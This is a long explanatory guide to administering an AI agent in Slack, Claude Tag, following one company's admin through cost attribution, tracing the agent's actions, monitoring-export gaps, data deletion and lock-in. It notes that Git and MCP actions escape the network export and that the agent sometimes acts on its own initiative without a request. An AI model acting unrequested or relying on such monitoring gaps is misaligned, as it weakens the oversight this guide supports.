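Ruth's $1,000 limit was a guess. Anthropic publishes no guidance on what a task costs. It advises companies to run a pilot with a limit they are comfortable with, then adjust it after seeing what each channel spends. This is reasonable because the work varies so much, but it means a company has to spend money before it can plan a budget. One month's spending in #redesign would be a poor guide to spending in #platform-eng, where Claude does longer programming tasks.

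Pilots from the summer need particular care because promotional credits may have made many of them look free. Anthropic's *Claude Tag launch promo for Claude Team and Enterprise* offered a one-time credit of $25,000 to each eligible Enterprise organization and $2,500 to each Team organization with at least 10 paid seats. The credit was shared across the organization and covered only work in channels. Any unused credit expired on 1 September 2026, even if Anthropic had issued it late in the summer.

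The usage page shows work covered by a promotional credit as $0.00, so a company that set its autumn budget from those figures would have badly underestimated the cost. The analytics page has a list-price column that includes the covered work and is a better basis for an estimate.

### Spending by person

Ruth can't limit what one employee spends in channels. An engineer who gives Claude several long tasks could use all of #platform-eng's $400, and his colleagues would then have to wait or ask Ruth for more. She could give each team its own channel, so that the channel's limit works as the team's budget, but one member could still spend all of it. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for companies that charge costs back to departments.

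On the Enterprise plan, Ferncastle can find out afterward who the money was spent for. Its Primary Owner can create a key for the Analytics API, which lets the company's own software retrieve usage data, including a daily cost for each Slack user. These figures don't change who pays. They identify people by Slack ID, so someone has to match the IDs to names.

When several people direct Claude in one thread, the cost of each reply counts toward the person whose message Claude was answering. If Ines asks for a chart and a colleague asks for two revisions, the colleague may account for most of the cost. The cost of a routine counts toward whoever set it up, so Nadia's total would include her Monday summary even if only the engineers read it.

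Some spending doesn't belong to any user, such as work Claude starts by itself in a thread that a bot began. Anthropic lists this spending in a row without a user. The same row includes Claude's monitoring, labeled "monitoring spend", which is confusing because Anthropic doesn't bill for monitoring. Ruth should check the row against the invoice before dividing the amount among departments.

She also has to choose the right report. Anthropic's *Get Per-User Cost* describes the older one, which leaves out all channel work, so an engineer who used Claude only in #platform-eng would seem to have cost nothing. Another drops all but the 100 largest entries for each period without warning.

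Even the right report is a poor measure of how much people choose to use Claude, because it includes work they didn't ask for. If Claude investigates a fault because Ines mentioned it in passing, the cost counts toward her.

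## Tracing an action to the person who asked for it

A cost report can show Ruth who used Claude, but not what they asked it to do. One Monday, she needs to trace two of Claude's actions to whoever asked for them. Claude has opened a pull request that removes the email telling customers their free trial is ending, and the engineer on call doesn't recognize the change. Claude's service account also looked up refunds by customer at 3:10 on Sunday morning, according to the data warehouse's log. Both actions are recorded under Claude's accounts, without a person's name.

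At launch, Anthropic promised admins a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. By July, Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* contradicted that promise, and in December Anthropic still tells admins, "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." Ruth has to use narrower records to work out who requested an action.

| Record | What it can show | Who can open it | Plan |
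| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Activity page | Routines, Claude's notes and some network requests | Owners | Team and Enterprise |
| Slack thread | What people asked and what Claude posted | Anyone in the channel | Team and Enterprise |
| The connected tool's own log | What Claude's account did in that tool | Whoever has access to that log | Team and Enterprise |
| Session transcript | Requests, replies, and Claude's tool calls and their results | Someone with a suitable Compliance API key | Enterprise |
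| Log of channel managers' changes | Changes to credentials and settings | Someone with a suitable Compliance API key | Enterprise |

In the organization's data and privacy settings, owners can also download an audit log export, which is different from the promised log. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API*, the export lists organization events from a limited period and contains no chat content.

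### The pull request

The pull request is easier to trace because Claude links it to the Slack thread it came from. The link takes Ruth to #platform-eng, a private channel, so she must be a member to read the thread. There she finds that Nadia asked Claude to reword the email and an engineer later replied, "Just remove it." In this case the thread is a better record than a log with a single requester for each task, which would have left out either Nadia or the engineer.

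But people can edit or delete Slack messages afterward. If the engineer deleted his reply, Ruth would see only Nadia's milder request in the thread. Anthropic says the session's transcript keeps deleted replies that Claude has already read and both versions of edited messages. Deleting the thread's first message makes Claude stop working there but leaves the transcript and the pull request in place. On the Enterprise plan, Ruth could recover the missing instruction from the transcript.

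The request could also have come from a one-to-one DM, which Ruth couldn't open in Slack. The pull request would look the same on GitHub, but if the sender had a linked Claude account, Ruth could rule out anyone whose account wasn't connected to that repository.

Sometimes nobody asked for the action. If an engineer mentioned complaints about the email and Claude opened the pull request on its own initiative, he would have prompted the change without requesting it. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* warns that work Claude starts by itself may not trace back to one person's deliberate request.

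### The warehouse query

The warehouse's log gives Ruth a time and an account, but no link to Slack. She gave Claude the same warehouse account in #analytics and #platform-eng, so she can't tell which channel the query came from. With a separate account for each channel, she would have known immediately. Pluto Security recommends account names that stand out in a log, such as "claude-tag-github", and Ferncastle could add the channel's name.

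Next, Ruth opens the Activity page, which only Owners can use. In July, when it was called the Audit page, people with the Admin role could open it too. It has three tabs:

- **Scheduled work** lists every routine in the organization. Its details include the person who created it.
- **Memory** links to the notes Claude has saved. They might explain why Claude misunderstood a request, but they aren't a record of who made it.
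- **Network events** lets Ruth download a file of the requests that went through Agent Proxy during a chosen hour.

In July, Anthropic showed the Network events tab only to organizations that had asked their account team to enable the export. Anthropic now lists the tab among the others on the page without mentioning that condition. Ruth should still check that she has the tab before she needs it. The hours are in UTC, so she may have to convert the time in the warehouse's log.

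### What a network event contains

Pluto Security published the event for the request that Agent Proxy blocked in its July test. It shortened the Slack IDs and hid the site's name but changed nothing else.

| Field | Value in the event | Meaning |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `decision` and `denial_reason` | Denied, because of policy | Agent Proxy blocked the request under its access rules |
| `host` | A site Pluto Security controlled | Where Claude tried to connect |
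| `protocol` | HTTP 1.1 | The version of the web protocol |
| `occurred_at` | 8 July 2026, 11:09:14 UTC | When it happened |
| `agent_id` | An ID beginning `cagt_` | The agent that made the request |
| `session_id` | An ID beginning `cse_` | The session the request came from |
| `kind` | Direct | A person's message led to the request |
| `participant_slack_user_ids` | One Slack user | The person who tagged Claude |
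| `threads` | A workspace, a channel and a timestamp | The Slack thread behind the request |
| `status` | OK | Unexplained, but it can't mean the request succeeded |

The thread's timestamp converts to 11:08:30 UTC, so Agent Proxy blocked the request about 44 seconds after the thread's first message. For a direct request like this one, the event contains almost everything an admin needs to find the person who made it. Tomas could match the IDs to names in Slack.

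However, the field for people is a list. If several colleagues were directing Claude in a thread, the event might contain all their IDs without showing whose message led to the request. The event also includes the site's name, but not the full address or anything Claude sent. If an event for the warehouse query had the same fields, Ruth could use it to find the thread, but not to see that Claude had asked about refunds. For that, she would have to match the event to the warehouse's log by time.

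A query at 3:10 on a Sunday may well have come from a routine. According to Pluto Security, the event format shows that events are meant to identify the routine behind an automatic request. Ruth could then look up the routine's creator. But Pluto never saw such an event, because its test routine posted to Slack in a way the export didn't cover.

### Requests missing from the export

Claude may have sent a request to the warehouse even if the file for that hour doesn't show one. Anthropic describes the export as "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without an entry. It tells admins to check the connected service's log and, on the Enterprise plan, the session's transcript.

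In July, the export also had a definite gap. Anthropic said it left out Git traffic, which carries code changes between Claude and GitHub, and traffic using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools. The download panel described the file as a log of "every network request Claude made in the selected hour", but then noted the two exclusions.

Pluto Security checked this by having Claude create a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The issue appeared on GitHub under Claude's account, but the export had no matching event for that hour or the hours around it. Pluto found that the export also left out Claude's Slack posts, which go through MCP.

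Code changes and other actions of this kind leave no trace in the export. Pluto concludes more generally that they "leave no trace," which is too strong, because the GitHub issue was itself a trace and Pluto tells admins to use GitHub's own log. But someone who monitored only the export would have missed the issue, and changes to code matter more than most web requests.

The gap almost certainly still applies to GitHub, because Anthropic now sends Claude's GitHub requests through a separate proxy and the export records traffic through Agent Proxy. Whether the gap still applies to MCP is less clear, because Anthropic's warning about missing entries is general. Ruth could have Claude use an MCP tool and then look for the event in the export. Finding it would show that the export now covers at least some MCP traffic, but not finding it would prove little, since any entry can be missing.

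This also limits the tracing procedure that Pluto Security recommends writing down before an incident: start with the connected tool's log, follow the link to Slack, then confirm the requester on the Activity page. The last step can work for a routine or a recorded network request. It doesn't work for the pull request, so Ruth has to rely on the thread or its transcript.

### Finding the right transcript

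On the Enterprise plan, Ruth can look for the query in the session transcripts. To retrieve them, she needs her company's own software or a compatible security product that uses the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says that only the Primary Owner can turn the API on. Owners can then create keys for their own organization.

Turning the API on after Sunday should still work. Anthropic's *Visibility* warns that Anthropic captures some records only while the API is on, but the transcripts it mentions come from sessions on employees' own computers. Claude Tag sessions run in the cloud by default, and Anthropic needs their transcripts anyway to resume work in a thread.

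If Ruth has a network event, its session ID begins with the same letters as the IDs in the API, so it probably leads straight to the transcript. Without an event, she has to search, and Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes several details that can mislead her:

- She can filter sessions by when they began, but not by when they were last active. Because a thread keeps its session, one that began in October could have run Sunday's query.
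- The documented fields for a session don't include its Slack channel or thread.
- Filtering by employee leaves out sessions that belong to Claude, as channel sessions do. A search for Ines would return none of her requests in #analytics, and a careless reviewer might conclude that she hadn't made any.

Each session has a field for the person who started it, and each message has a field for its sender. Either field can be empty. The person who started a session appears only in the list of sessions, because Anthropic always leaves that field blank when it returns the transcript.

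The transcript can contain the query and the data Claude got back. By default, the API cuts each of these off at 10,000 bytes, but Ruth can request up to about a megabyte. The API doesn't return images or the model's thinking. Ruth can see what people told Claude and what it did, but she may not be able to tell from the transcript why Claude chose to look up refunds.

### Direct requests, routines and personal connectors

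Suppose the transcript shows that the query was part of a weekly refund summary. The session fields don't include a scheduled task's name or schedule, so Ruth has to find the matching routine under Scheduled work. Its "Created by" entry lists an engineer, but any channel member can edit a routine, so a colleague may have added the customers' names later. Ruth would have to find the request for that change in Slack or in a transcript.

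She should also check that the routine's details show who created it. Anthropic said in July that they did, but Pluto Security didn't find the creator's name in the details it captured that month. Pluto recommends keeping a separate list of routines and their owners. Without one, an admin might have to search Slack for the thread where someone set up the routine.

If Ines had let Claude use her own warehouse connector in a channel, the tracing would have started from her name.

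| | Direct request in a channel | Routine | Task with a personal connector |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Whose name the warehouse records | Claude's account | Claude's account | The employee who asked |
| Where to look for the person | The Slack thread, a network event or the transcript | Scheduled work, or the thread where someone set it up | The warehouse's own log |
| What may remain unclear | Whose instruction led to the action | Who changed the routine later | Whether the employee or Claude ran the query |

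A personal connector makes it easy to identify the person who asked, but can hide Claude's part in the work. If Ruth searched the warehouse's log for Claude's account, she would miss the queries Claude ran under employees' names. She also couldn't open those employees' private sessions to see what Claude did.

### Who changed the channel's access

Ruth may also need to know how Claude got access. Suppose the query had come from #redesign, where she never connected the warehouse. If Nadia is the channel manager there, she could have added the credential herself.

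Anthropic records channel managers' changes in the organization's audit log, which Enterprise customers read through the Compliance API. The Activity page doesn't show these changes. For a credential, the log records who created, updated, rotated or deleted it, which channel it was for and which role allowed the change, but never the secret itself. The log also records when someone assigns a channel to a channel manager role or removes it from one.

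For other settings, the log shows which fields a channel manager changed but not the new values. Ruth could see that Nadia had edited the channel's instructions, but not what Nadia wrote. Ruth would have to read the current instructions, which someone might have changed since.

Anthropic captures activity events only while the Compliance API is on, so these records, unlike Claude's transcripts, may not exist for periods when it was off. Ferncastle should turn it on before appointing channel managers. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* advises companies to export activity records they need for more than six years.

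### What admins can read

Anthropic's statement that admins have no page or export of individual messages could mislead Enterprise employees, because it is about the admin settings. Their company can still retrieve the text of requests and replies through the Compliance API. A key can cover the whole organization, so Ruth might be able to read what the lawyers asked Claude in #legal without joining the channel. Ferncastle should limit who holds a key as carefully as it limits who can join its private channels.

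The API may return DMs too. Anthropic says it returns Claude Tag sessions that people start in Slack, and its list of excluded sessions doesn't mention Claude Tag DMs. Wu advises using DMs for personnel matters. This keeps the conversation away from colleagues in a channel, but compliance staff at an Enterprise company may still be able to read it. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the API also returns the private sessions behind personal-connector tasks.

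On the Team plan, Ruth could use the Activity page, read Claude's notes and see each channel's spending. She could also read threads in the channels she belongs to. Anthropic would still keep transcripts, but she couldn't retrieve them through the API. She could still trace the pull request through its link to Slack.

The refund query could be much harder to trace. Ruth could check Scheduled work and ask people in #analytics and #platform-eng whether they recognized the query. But if someone had asked for the data in a thread and then deleted the request, and the export had no entry, she might never find out who asked.

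## A request to delete what Claude has read

Deleting a Slack message can hide a request from Ruth, but it doesn't remove the text from Anthropic's records.

Suppose a customer complains that the sign-up form rejected them. Ines asks Claude what went wrong in a thread in #analytics and pastes in the complaint, with the customer's name, email address and phone number. Claude looks up the customer's record in the data warehouse, answers in the thread and publishes a web page about the fault that uses this customer as an example. It also saves a note about the case. A month later, the customer asks Ferncastle to delete their personal details.

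### What Anthropic stores

In August, Anthropic listed eight kinds of data that it stores for a Slack workspace. Half of them could easily contain the customer's details.

| What Anthropic stores | What it contains | Could the customer's details be there? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Session transcripts | Messages and files Claude read, who sent them, whatever it retrieved, and everything it said and did | Yes |
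| Notes | Claude's memory for each channel, workspace and DM | Yes, if Claude saved them |
| Published pages | Web pages that Claude put on claude.ai | Yes |
| Routines | Instructions and the history of each run | Yes, if a routine dealt with the complaint |
| Scopes | Settings and instructions for workspaces and channels | Only if someone typed them there |
| Access bundles | Connections and credentials | Very unlikely |
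| Account links | The link between each employee's Slack and Claude accounts | No |
| The app's credential | The token Claude uses to read and post in Slack | No |

The thread's transcript probably has the details twice, once from Ines's message and once from the warehouse. Other transcripts may have them too, because Anthropic also stores the results of Claude's Slack searches. If a lawyer in #legal asked about complaints and Claude's search found Ines's message, the customer's phone number would also be in a transcript from #legal.

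Anthropic stores DMs in the same way. If Ines had discussed the customer with Claude in a DM, neither disconnecting her Claude account nor leaving Ferncastle would delete that transcript.

Ferncastle has to delete some copies itself. These include the original record in the warehouse, anything Claude wrote into another tool, such as a GitHub issue about the fault, and transcripts that Ferncastle has downloaded through the Compliance API. If the company runs sandboxes on its own machines, sessions can leave transcripts and uploaded files on them, and none of Anthropic's deletion controls reach those.

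### Deleting the Slack message

Ines's message and any file attached to it stay in the transcript even if she deletes them from Slack. Likewise, when Anthropic deletes its data, her message and Claude's reply stay in Slack until Ferncastle deletes them there.

Editing out the phone number is worse than deleting the message. The transcript keeps both versions of an edited message, and on the Enterprise plan, an edit that reaches Claude counts as activity in the thread, so it can postpone automatic deletion.

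Ines should still delete the message, and Claude's reply if it repeats the details, before Ruth does anything else. Otherwise Claude could find the details again and copy them into a new transcript.

Ruth then looks for a way to delete the thread's transcript, but neither Slack nor her Claude settings have a control for deleting an individual transcript. The command "@Claude !restart" starts a fresh session in the thread, but Anthropic archives the old session with its full transcript. The Compliance API can retrieve the transcript but can't delete it.

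For requests that these controls don't cover, Anthropic tells customers to write to its privacy address or their account team. Ruth should do this early. It is the only route that might remove one thread's transcript without affecting the rest of the channel, although Anthropic doesn't promise to grant a request or say how long one takes.

### Deleting the note and the page

The note looks easier to remove, since anyone in #analytics can tell Claude to forget it and Ruth can delete it herself. She should also check the workspace notes.

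However, Anthropic said in August that deleting an entry removes it only from what Claude reads and from the memory files people can see. Earlier versions of the memory stay in storage until someone deletes all the data for that scope. To erase a channel note completely, Ruth would have to delete everything Anthropic stores for #analytics. For a workspace note, the same rule seems to mean disconnecting Ferncastle's entire Slack workspace. A phone number in the wrong set of notes could therefore be very hard to erase completely.

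The published page follows Ferncastle's rules for shared artifacts, Anthropic's term for documents and pages that Claude creates. Anthropic keeps artifacts indefinitely by default. Enterprise customers can have them deleted after a set period, but according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, the period restarts whenever someone opens or edits the artifact, so a page that people keep consulting won't expire. This setting also never deletes an artifact published with a public link.

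### Larger deletions

Ruth's other options all delete much more than the customer asked for. The table gives their effects as Anthropic described them in August.

| Action | What it deletes | What it leaves |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Delete a note | The current entry | Earlier versions and all transcripts |
| Delete a routine | The routine and the sessions it ran | Notes and other sessions |
| Remove the scope for #analytics | The channel's transcripts, notes and routines so far, and pages published from it | Workspace notes, other channels' transcripts and everything in Slack |
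| Delete #analytics in Slack | The same data, along with the Slack channel | Workspace notes and other channels' transcripts |
| Disconnect the workspace | Transcripts, notes, channel routines, published pages, settings and account links for the whole workspace, including DM transcripts | Slack messages, the app and its credential, access bundles, and routines set up in DMs |
| Uninstall the app | The same data, plus the app's credential | Slack messages, access bundles, and routines set up in DMs |

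Removing the scope is the smallest step that is sure to delete the thread's transcript. It also deletes the channel's note on how to count sign-ups, every routine the analysts have set up, and the transcripts of threads where Claude is still working. Claude stays in #analytics but starts again with only the access it inherits, so Ruth would have to reconnect the warehouse. The option isn't in every channel's menu, and removing the scope wouldn't delete the copy in #legal.

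Disconnecting the workspace would delete that copy too, but that is too drastic for one customer's request. If Ruth disconnected it by mistake, she might be able to cancel the deletion by pairing the same workspace and organization again within a few minutes.

Tomas isn't an Owner, but he can cause almost the same deletion by uninstalling the app, and he could easily do it by accident. When Claude stops responding across a workspace, the usual fix is to reinstall the app. Anthropic warns Slack admins to install over the existing copy, because uninstalling it first deletes the workspace's data. On Slack's Enterprise Grid, however, removing an app that covers the whole grid deletes nothing, so an admin could wrongly believe the data was gone.

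Everything stays in storage even if someone archives the channel, removes Claude from it, turns Claude off or lets the Claude plan lapse.

### How long deletion takes

Anthropic says deletion begins right away and finishes in the background. Copies can remain in backups for "a limited period", but Anthropic doesn't say how long. In its help article from the launch period, Anthropic said it would delete conversations within 30 days after a customer disconnected or uninstalled the app.

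Anthropic can keep some data much longer. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, which covers its commercial products generally, it can keep prompts and responses for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as violating its usage policy, and the scores from those systems for up to seven years. It also keeps data connected with feedback, such as a thumbs-down rating or a bug report, for five years. A complaint about a sign-up form is unlikely to be flagged, but someone at Ferncastle might well have rated Claude's answer.

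Ruth therefore shouldn't tell the customer that pressing Delete immediately removes every copy. She can say which copies Ferncastle has deleted and what it has asked Anthropic to remove.

### Which deletions leave a record

If the customer later asks for proof of deletion, Ruth may not find it in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic's audit log for the organization shows when an Owner disconnects a workspace or removes a channel's scope. It doesn't include deletions that begin in Slack, so Tomas could uninstall the app and delete a year of transcripts without leaving an entry. It also doesn't include sessions deleted by the newer automatic setting. Anthropic's list of these events doesn't mention deletions of single notes or routines.

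For ordinary Claude chats on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic says its audit logs do track deletions under a retention period. Until it does the same for Claude Tag, Ferncastle needs its own record of each request, with the date, what someone deleted and any reply from Anthropic.

### Automatic deletion on the Enterprise plan

In August, Claude Tag had no automatic retention period, so a transcript stayed until someone took one of the steps above. An Enterprise Owner can now use the "Retention policy" setting to delete sessions and their transcripts after 30 to 36,500 days (about 100 years) without activity.

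Suppose Ruth sets the minimum of 30 days. The count for a thread restarts whenever Claude works there or receives a message, a reaction, an edit or a button click. Reading the thread in Slack doesn't restart it. Once a session has passed the limit, Anthropic may take up to 30 more days to delete it. The customer's details could stay in the transcript for about 60 days after the last activity. They could stay longer if a colleague adds a thumbs-up in the sixth week, before Anthropic has deleted the session.

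The setting also applies to sessions that were already inactive when Ruth turned it on, and deletion can begin within an hour. It could cover this customer's thread, which has been quiet for a month, but Ruth can't limit it to one thread or exempt a channel or person. She would also permanently delete every other old session at Ferncastle, and Anthropic wouldn't notify the people who had used them. The lawyers would first have to save any transcript they needed for a dispute.

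A short retention period also makes security incidents harder to investigate. Ruth needed a transcript to find out who had asked for the refund data, and she might not have noticed the query until two months later, when the transcript could already have been deleted. Ferncastle has to choose between keeping less personal data and being able to investigate what Claude did with it.

The setting deletes only sessions. Notes, published pages, routines and the network events stay, as do files that sessions left on Ferncastle's own machines. The setting also misses some sessions, including those from early access to Claude Tag and DMs from employees who have linked a Claude account from outside Ferncastle's organization. So if Claude saved the customer's phone number in a note, the number would still be there after the session was deleted.

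The Enterprise setting that limits how long Anthropic keeps a company's chats, projects and artifacts doesn't apply to Claude Tag's transcripts or memory. But a separate retention period for cloud sessions, if the company has one, can delete Claude Tag sessions too.

### The Team plan

Customers on the Team plan don't have the Retention policy setting. Anthropic keeps their transcripts until the customer removes a channel's data, disconnects the workspace, uninstalls the app or deletes its Claude organization. If Ferncastle were on the Team plan and cancelled its subscription without doing any of these, Anthropic would keep storing the complaint from Ferncastle's customer.

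The details would also be harder to find without the Compliance API, because Ruth couldn't check whether they had reached a transcript in #legal. She could search Slack for threads that mention the customer, but she wouldn't find search results that Claude read and didn't repeat. A request to Anthropic matters more for a Team customer, and it should name every channel where someone might have asked about the complaint.

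### Training on stored data

The customer might also ask whether Anthropic has trained its models on their details. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. It makes this promise while describing its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's account of what Claude Tag stores doesn't mention training.

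The same promise may well apply to Claude Tag, but neither document states this explicitly. Ferncastle should check its contract or get a written answer from Anthropic. If a commercial customer's contract permits it, Anthropic may also anonymize the customer's data for research or statistics, and may then keep it for longer.

### Zero data retention and health data

Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't store a customer's prompts or Claude's responses after returning them. Claude Tag keeps transcripts and notes, so Anthropic doesn't offer it to organizations with zero data retention, and no setting changes that.

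If a company adopts zero data retention after connecting Slack, Claude stops responding there, but Anthropic said in August that it doesn't delete what it has already stored, so an Owner has to disconnect each workspace. A company that wants both zero data retention and Claude in Slack can ask Anthropic about creating a second Claude organization without the restriction and connecting Slack to that. Claude would then work in Slack, but Anthropic would store whatever Claude read there.

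A company that handles patient data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, needs a contract called a business associate agreement before it gives that data to Claude. Anthropic doesn't cover Claude Tag under this agreement. Claude Tag isn't available once a customer applies the HIPAA configuration for Claude Code and Cowork, two other Anthropic products.

An Enterprise customer can accept the agreement without applying that configuration. Anthropic's coverage table for this case lists only Claude Code and Cowork, so it's unclear whether Claude Tag would still run. If it did, employees would have to keep patient data out of any channel Claude could read, which is hard to enforce in Slack. Team customers can't enable HIPAA, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*.

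### What a company loses by leaving

Disconnecting Slack would solve Ferncastle's deletion problem, but Claude would lose everything it had learned about how the company works. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has criticized Claude Tag because that loss gives customers a reason to stay.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that the leading AI models perform so similarly, and customers can switch between them so easily, that competition will push the price of using a model toward the cost of running it. To earn lasting profits, AI companies need to sell products that are harder to leave. They describe Claude Tag as perhaps the first release from a major AI company designed to work like a digital employee. Such a worker, present in every team, soon holds knowledge that nobody has written down, and it "effectively cannot be fired" unless the company selling it makes that knowledge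 portable.

This is a forecast, and Narayanan and Kapur don't describe a company that tried to leave Claude Tag and found it too costly. They also expect businesses to resist digital workers more than other AI products for this reason.

The newsletter AlphaSignal, in *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership*, takes up Narayanan's criticism but adds that customers can read, correct and delete the notes in Claude's memory. AlphaSignal is concerned with whether a company can take that memory with it in a form another model could use. It also points out that access can end for reasons a customer doesn't control. On 12 June 2026, shortly before Claude Tag's launch, Anthropic said a US government directive required it to suspend two of its models for all customers.

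Anthropic hasn't built the export that AlphaSignal asks for. It leaves both the transcripts and the notes out of an organization's data exports.

Even so, the notes may be the easiest part to move. They are short, and Ruth can open the files and copy the text into a document that any other model can read. That would be tedious across hundreds of channels, but possible. The questions people asked and Claude's answers remain in Slack. On the Team plan, without the Compliance API, Ferncastle would lose the record of how Claude reached those answers.

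Other parts of the setup would take more work to replace. Ferncastle would have to rebuild its routines and channel settings in another product, and its employees would have to learn to direct a different agent. Narayanan and Kapur include this kind of dependence in their argument, along with the skills people lose when they stop doing a task themselves, and a better export wouldn't fix either problem.

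AlphaSignal advises companies to keep lasting knowledge in their own code repositories, documents and written procedures, and to use Claude's memory only for short facts. Anthropic also wants notes kept short, and suggests storing longer instructions in a repository and linking to documents instead of repeating them in memory. This would also simplify Ferncastle's next deletion request, because Ferncastle can edit its own documents at any time. Transcripts would still include whatever Claude read from those documents.

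If Ferncastle decides to leave, Ruth should copy the notes and the routines' instructions before she disconnects the workspace, because Anthropic then deletes the notes and the channels' routines. Afterward she should cancel Claude's keys in the warehouse and the other tools, because the access bundles that hold those keys stay in her Claude organization.
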